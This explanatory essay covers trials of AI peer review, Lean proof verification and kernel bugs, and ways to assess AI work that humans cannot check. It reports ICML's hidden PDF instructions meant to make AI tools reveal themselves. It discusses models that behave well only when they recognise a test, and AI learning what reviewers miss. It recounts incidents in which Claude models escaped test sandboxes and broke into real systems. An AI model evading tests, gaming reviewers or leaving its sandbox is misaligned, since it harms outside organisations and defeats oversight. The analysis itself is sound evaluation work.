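The separate stages clearly helped, but the system sometimes found a fault and then left it out of the final review. The stage for significance caught 53% of the errors of that kind, while the final review mentioned only 45%.

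The comparison is between two ways of using AI, so it can't show that the system finds more errors than people do. The result of one in 79 can't show this either, since that experiment used different papers and a different flaw. The catch rate is also hard to judge without a false alarm rate, since the survey suggests that false or trivial criticisms were a real problem. Finally, a language model wrote the errors, and they may be easier for another language model to spot than researchers' own.

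### Better than paid reviewers?

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) directly compares AI reviews with human ones. It uses 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before they are submitted to a journal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers. An OpenAI model chose the AI review over the human one in every pair, and three former journal editors, who judged ten pairs, chose it 87% of the time, as Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review "Better Than Humans at Their Best"* (2026) reports. Incorrect claims were also about a third as frequent in the AI reviews as in the human ones.

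King, who directs the institute that runs the service, had expected to find a good case for human reviewers, which makes the result more credible. The AI judge may have favoured AI writing, but King and Worthington tested for this by having the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. The editors' judgements are more persuasive, although ten papers is a very small sample. Other research is less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a comparison on 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which the human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's.

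RapidPeer asks reviewers to help authors improve a draft, and tells them not to focus on whether it meets a journal's standard. The result therefore supports using AI to advise authors, but it is much weaker evidence on whether AI can choose which papers to publish. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the advice led to better papers.

They nevertheless suggest that at some journals, an editor could decide from the paper, an AI review and the author's reply, and call in a human reviewer only when necessary. This would be much faster, but it would remove the people who catch what the AI misses. It would also make mistakes more uniform. Human reviewers have different blind spots, so a paper that one committee undervalues may do well with another. If every journal used the same model, an unusual kind of paper that the model undervalued could be rejected everywhere. King and Worthington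 similarly worry that AI reviews could push science towards conventional ideas.

### Scores depend on the model

Choosing papers requires a score or a ranking, and AI reviewers differ greatly in the scores they give. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six of them rate the same 150 papers. Four rated between 80% and 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, and the other two gave 7% and 17% that rating. The ICLR conference, another large machine learning venue, accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions that year.

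A conference could correct for leniency by ranking the papers and accepting the top quarter, but that would not fix disagreement about the order. The rank correlation between pairs of AI reviewers ranged from 0.15, which is almost no agreement, to 0.66. The average scores of the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 had a correlation of 0.59. Those averages combined several reviewers, so the best-matched AI models agreed with each other about as well as two whole committees did.

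Running the same model again can change the score too. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had each of six models review ten papers ten times. A single paper's scores typically varied by about half a point for four of the models, but by 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Newer models are not always more consistent. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), which had AI models grade research by AI agents, GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%.

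*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared AI scores with decisions at ICLR 2026. Human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones on average. The gap was only 0.87 points for a GPT model and almost zero for two open models. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI, because the human scores helped determine which papers ICLR accepted. An AI with better judgement than the reviewers would also have shown a smaller gap. But nobody has shown that these models have better judgement, and if chairs relied on their scores, a paper's fate would depend heavily on which model they chose.

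### The ICML trial of two policies

ICML 2026 ran a large randomised experiment on AI use by human reviewers. One policy banned AI altogether. The other let reviewers use it to understand a paper and to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed the permissive policy, the organisers moved 1,686 at random to the ban. Kim and colleagues report almost identical outcomes:

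| | AI banned | Limited AI help allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers, rated reviews very slightly higher where the conference allowed AI. Those reviews' extra length may explain about half of the difference. A separate comparison of reviewers randomly assigned to one policy or the other found no difference in quality.

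Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using it in a way the policy did not allow. They often blamed their workload or uncertainty about the limits.

ICML caught few of the reviewers who broke its rules on using AI. It hid instructions in the PDFs telling any AI that read the paper to include two particular phrases in its output. The organisers put the chance of even one false accusation among some 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000, a much stronger guarantee than NeurIPS had for its detector of AI-written position papers. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that the method flagged 795 reviews by 506 people and that a person verified each case. But the method worked only if a reviewer gave the PDF to an AI, the AI followed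 the instructions, and the reviewer left the phrases in the review.

The experiment tested the effect of a policy on AI use, and the effect of AI help may be larger. Among randomly assigned reviewers, the 95% interval for the policy's effect on scores ran from about −0.07 to 0.07 points. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using AI, 69 percentage points more than under the ban. If the policy changed use by that much, AI help changed scores by no more than about 0.1 points on average. But among randomly assigned reviewers, the detector Pangram labelled 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written and 35% of the rest, a difference of 13 percentage points. If that is closer to the true change in use, AI help could have changed scores by more than half a point.

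The acceptance rate can also stay the same while the set of accepted papers changes. In 2021, the two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and accepted 23.4% and 22.1% of them, but each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

Most importantly, neither policy let AI judge a paper, so the lack of a clear effect is not evidence against a system that writes its own reviews. Good results for reviewers who use AI to polish their sentences would not have supported such a system either.

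### Feedback for reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier, more direct test of an AI tool. The trial randomly selected about half of ICLR 2025's 44,831 reviews for private feedback. The system, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, looked for vague criticism, questions that the submission already answered and rude remarks. For example, if a reviewer asked for results on a model that the submission already covered, the system pointed to the table. It did not see the reviewer's scores or suggest new criticisms. Automated checks blocked badly formed feedback, and reviewers could ignore the feedback they received.

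Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. Those reviewers had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't measure the average benefit of sending feedback. Across all reviewers selected for feedback, reviews grew by only 14 words more than in the control group. Authors' replies were 6% longer, which may mean the reviews gave them more to answer.

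The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial shows that such a tool can make some reviews clearer for about 50 cents each, but a clearer review can still be wrong. The system seldom commented on misunderstandings because its designers allowed such comments only when it could quote the passage that proved the mistake.

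NeurIPS designed a more ambitious experiment for 2026. For each paper, it randomly assigns a participating reviewer to work without AI, with an AI assistant and minimal guidance, or with the same kind of assistant and more structured guidance. NeurIPS records what reviewers ask the assistant, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition each reviewer worked under. Authors and reviewers must both consent. The conference does not appear to have published results yet.

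The recorded conversations should show what reviewers do with AI, which researchers in the ICML trial had to infer from surveys and a detector. But area chairs' ratings are an imperfect measure of review quality. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which people rated reviews more highly when researchers had lengthened them without adding useful information. Since AI tends to lengthen reviews, NeurIPS would also need to check whether the criticisms in them are correct.

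### Roles that AI can have now

The evidence is good enough to justify using AI as an extra reader. Many people found its reviews useful, it catches a fair share of planted errors, and a wrong criticism does limited harm if a person checks it before it affects the decision. AI is most promising in this role when it looks for factual errors, because a reviewer can verify that an equation is wrong more easily than that a paper is unimportant. The evidence also justifies using AI to give reviewers feedback, since the ICLR trial had a control group and left reviewers in charge of their own reviews.

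An extra review is most useful if the other reviewers have formed their own opinions first. At AAAI's 2027 conference, reviewers can't see the AI review until they have submitted their own. AISTATS's *Call for Papers* sets out a similar rule for its 2027 conference, where an AI review will focus on factual correctness. Hiding the official AI review helps less if reviewers have privately consulted the same model. Two human reviews and an AI review may then all contain the same mistake, and the area chair may take that for independent agreement.

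AAAI also plans to give senior committee members AI summaries of reviewers' discussions, a new role that the pilot's results do not cover. A summary that leaves out one reviewer's doubt about a proof could affect a decision more than a long list of minor criticisms would.

AI has not yet earned a role in scoring papers or deciding which to accept. The models disagree too much, and unlike a formal proof that a computer can check, a paper has no official right answer to test them against. AAAI still leaves every decision to people.

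### A trial that could settle more

A conference could learn much more by combining the methods it already has. It could give AI reviews to a random half of its papers and send some papers from each half to two committees. With 882 papers in each group reviewed by both committees, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in disagreement between committees from 23% to 17.5%. But the AI might lead both committees to the same wrong answer, so the trial would also need planted errors.

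With the authors' consent, the chairs could insert one serious error into each of 80 papers in each group. If the committees' catch rate rose from 20% to 40%, the chairs would have about an 80% chance of detecting the rise. They would have to give the authors a decision based on the correct version and tell the reviewers about the inserted errors afterwards. To measure the missing false alarm rate, experts could check a sample of the reviews' criticisms without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them.

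The chairs could test an AI's scoring by having it rank the papers assigned to both committees, without showing either committee the ranking. They would decide in advance how closely the AI must agree with each committee, using the committees' agreement with each other as the baseline. Experts could then judge the papers on which the AI differed from both committees, without knowing who had chosen which. Over the following years, the chairs could compare how many of the AI's choices and how many of the committees' choices turned out to contain serious errors or failed to replicate.

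The chairs would have to repeat even a successful trial on papers written after authors knew that an AI would score them, because authors adapt. If authors learn that an AI reviewer rewards long lists of experiments, they will add experiments whether or not the paper needs them. AAAI keeps its exact prompts secret to make this harder, but authors can still learn from the reviews they receive.

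## What if no human could do the check?

The proposed trial of AI reviewers needs experts who can read a disputed paper and say who was right, but some work is too large for that. In 1998 the mathematicians Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that spheres can't be packed more tightly than the way grocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and could say only that they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then set out to have a computer check it, and the check was finished in 2014.

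Those referees could at least try to read the proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with Claude, was 17 million lines of code. At ten seconds a line, reading it once would take more than 20 years of full-time work. No human could do that review, so there was no human catch rate to use as a baseline. Mathematicians still had good reason to accept the proof within a day.

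### How a computer checks a proof

Checking a proof can be far easier than finding one, just as anyone can confirm that a finished sudoku is right without knowing how the solver did it. Alpöge's proof is in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. The check works like this:

1. A person or an AI writes the proof in Lean, often with shortcuts that leave routine steps for the software to fill in.
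2. A large program called the elaborator expands this into a complete proof in a very simple formal language.
3. A much smaller program, the kernel, goes through the expanded proof and confirms that each step follows from Lean's logical rules.

Only the kernel has to be right. If Claude reasons badly or the elaborator fills a gap wrongly, the kernel should reject the result. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) consider this arrangement a natural fit for mathematics done with AI, since nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

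Lean can also list every assumption, or axiom, that a theorem depends on. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found only Lean's three standard axioms on this list, all of which mathematicians use routinely. If Claude had assumed another fact without proving it, that fact would have appeared there too.

Anthropic had a great deal to gain from a correct proof, but nobody needed its permission to run the check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, which several separately written kernels then accepted. The fastest kernel took less than four minutes on a large computer. Sutherland ran his own checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product, but nobody has to rely on his report. He posted the files with instructions,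 and anyone whose computer has enough memory can repeat the work.

### A false proof that two checkers accepted

Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers. The disproof was false, but Lean accepted it. De Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. His team had a fix ready an hour after receiving a clear report of the bug.

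The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote separately in another programming language. Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but the old version had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept a certain kind of expression, and the false proof put that kind of expression in the skipped part. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design.

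Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under heavy human supervision. Relying on this proof is still slightly circular, because the official kernel checks it. A fault in Lean's compiler could also make a correct program run incorrectly. The developers therefore made a version in the language Rust, con-ron, since Rust's compiler is unlikely to have the same fault.

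A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to get past all of these, along with several kernels from outside developers. That is barely possible, and much harder than getting past 12 tired referees.

The size of proofs may become a problem. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. De Moura says the present way of running outside kernels won't scale to the billion-line libraries that some people now propose. If only a few companies own computers large enough to repeat a check, outsiders will have to trust those companies again.

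### What people still have to read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A person has to decide whether that is the right statement.

Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when *n* is 3 or more. Someone could write this in Lean for all natural numbers, and it would compile. But the statement would be false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

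That mistake would come to light, because nobody could prove the false statement without exploiting a bug. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because its proof compiles but establishes less than readers think. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code according to Buzzard, and in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a lesser result, Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more than that, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" may assume that it proves the paper's main theorem.

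For the Riemann hypothesis, people have to read very little. If ζ is the Riemann zeta function, the Lean statement says that for every complex number *s*,

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \ne 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit the proof. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. An institution gets the same protection when it fixes its acceptance criterion before testing a tool.

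Other statements are far longer. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra. Someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by an AI, to be sure what it proves. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom could prove it. The proof is decent evidence that the statement isn't false, but much less evidence that it is as strong as the intended theorem.

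A certificate also doesn't cover the explanation that comes with it. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about equations for fluid flow, and published a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two don't match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem still stands, but the Lean check doesn't assure mathematicians that the written argument is correct. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose into code is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns every possible text, and people can still check one short statement, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

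The benefits office could use the same method for part of its work. A programmer could prove that the software calculates payments exactly as the written rules require. If somebody had typed in last year's income limit, though, the proof would still be valid but the payments would be wrong.

### Where no certificate exists

AI companies face a harder version of the problem. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering in August 2026, according to Mediafax's *Claude, asistentul AI creat de Anthropic, își va dezvolta următorul model*. The company says Claude leads 26% of the work of developing its models, meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. About 90% of the work involves substantial collaboration with Claude. An engineer could read any one of the resulting code changes, but the staff presumably can't read all of them closely.

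The companies also need to know whether a new model will behave well. Nobody has been able to express "this model is safe" as a formal statement in Lean, so they have to rely on tests, which AI also helps to run. In its alignment assessment of one model, Anthropic drew on automated monitoring of the model's use inside the company and an automated audit of its behaviour to check whether the model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The assessment also includes Claude's review of it.

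Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies such evidence to the risk of a catastrophe. It argues that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because of the alignment assessment. If such misalignment did exist, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. These include tested automated monitoring and reviews of changes to the company's code. Most of the reassurance therefore has to come from the claim that severe misalignment would have been noticed. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass the audit and still misbehave in ordinary use.

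Claude reviewed this risk assessment too. If it points out a gap in the argument, people can check for themselves, so the criticism is useful whoever made it. Its approval is worth much less, because a fault that Anthropic's models share could affect both the assessment and the review. METR had a private version of the report, but its published review covers the section on automated research, not the one on misalignment.

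### Five substitutes for a human baseline

An institution that can't compare a tool with people has other kinds of evidence. This table ranks them by how much they can establish before anyone relies on the work:

| | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Machine-checkable certificate | Every step follows from listed assumptions | The formal statement is wrong or too weak |
| 2. Planted errors | The catch rate for faults like the planted ones | Real faults are of a different kind |
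| 3. Smaller tasks that people can check | How often the tool is wrong on those tasks | Large tasks go wrong in new ways |
| 4. Agreement between differently built tools | Neither tool has found a fault | Both tools miss the same faults |
| 5. Later outcomes | What actually happened | The harm comes first, or nobody notices it |

Certificates come first because they cover every step instead of a sample. They are available only for work that someone can specify exactly, which includes some software. Con-leche, for example, is an AI-written program with a certificate for its most important property. An AI company could begin with the small programs its safety most depends on, such as those that keep a model under test off the internet.

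Planted errors are the best general substitute because the tester knows the right answers. Old bugs can serve the same purpose. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested AI code review on 21 known bugs from four software projects. A model received the code from before the repair and had three attempts at each bug. A bug counted as found if the model produced an input that made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to obey.

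Much of the difficulty was in working out what the code was meant to do. Engineers who can't read all of an AI's code may do more good by writing down the rules the code must follow, just as mathematicians focus on the statement of a theorem.

A newer model, Mythos 5.2, found 15 of the 21 bugs without being told the rule. But some of the models had evidently learned about the older bugs in training, since they could describe them without seeing the code. Mythos 5.2 found ten of the 12 bugs that at least one model recognised, and five of the nine that none did. Five out of nine is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 21% to 86%. The test was also generous, because a model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt, so a company would still have to measure false alarms.

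Smaller tasks rank third because success on them may not carry over to larger ones. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 changes to a company's software in a week and engineers thoroughly check 100 chosen at random. If they find no faults, the rule of three still allows up to about 300 faulty changes among the 10,000. The engineers might also approve two changes that are each harmless but together switch off an alarm. Correct pieces of software often don't add up to a correct whole, unlike correct steps in a Lean proof, which always do.

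### How agreement can mislead

A company that can't check an AI reviewer might add a second one. As with two human checkers, the gain depends on whether they miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 5% overall, but the second misses 60% of the faults that get past the first. Far more faults then get past both than if their misses were independent:

$$\text{independent: } 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\% \qquad\qquad \text{related: } 0.05 \times 0.60 = 3\%$$

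Of 10,000 faults, 300 get through instead of 25. Each reviewer misses 5% of the faults in both cases, so testing them separately can't reveal the difference. A third reviewer may not help much. If it misses 80% of the faults that got past the other two, 240 still get through.

Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Models matched more often if they came from the same developer or shared a basic design, and also if both were accurate. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger share of them in common. The questions could explain some of this, because accurate models tend to fail only on hard ones, where one wrong answer may be especially plausible.

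*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean errors that rise and fall together exactly. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. That comparison is rough, because the human figures come from other research and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models are also old now. Still, the result suggests that asking three chatbots and counting their votes is a poor check.

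Neither of these measurements can replace the 60% in the example, because they concern wrong answers and forecasts. A company needs to know what share of the faults missed by one reviewer are also missed by the other. It can estimate this by giving both reviewers the same planted errors and recording which ones each misses. Suppose the first misses 50 out of 1,000, and the second misses 30 of those 50. The 95% interval for that share runs from about 45% to 74%. If the first reviewer's miss rate is 5%, between 2.3% and 3.7% of such faults get past both.

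Tools built in different ways should share fewer errors. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes this point about Lean and Claude. Lean's kernel follows exact rules, while Claude works by statistical patterns. Two language models from different companies are much more alike, since they learn in similar ways from much of the same text.

Even real differences offer less protection if someone is searching for a way past both checkers. A proof would rarely trigger two unrelated bugs by chance, but the false Collatz proof exploited both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI had seen a public report of nanoda's bug. An AI that gets rewarded whenever its code passes review could similarly learn what the reviewers overlook. The company should keep some checks out of the AI's training and have people look into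 cases where the reviewers disagree.

### Waiting to see what happens

Later outcomes rank last because they arrive too late to prevent the first harm, but they can still correct a company's view of its tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the company searched its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Anthropic found three incidents in which a Claude model had got onto the internet during a security test and broken into a real organisation's systems.

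The evidence was already in Anthropic's transcripts, but the company started this search only after another company's accident. A regular search of a random sample might have found the incidents sooner. Anthropic could also add the three incidents to the planted errors it uses to test its monitoring software. If the software missed any of them, Anthropic would need to fix it before the next model arrives.
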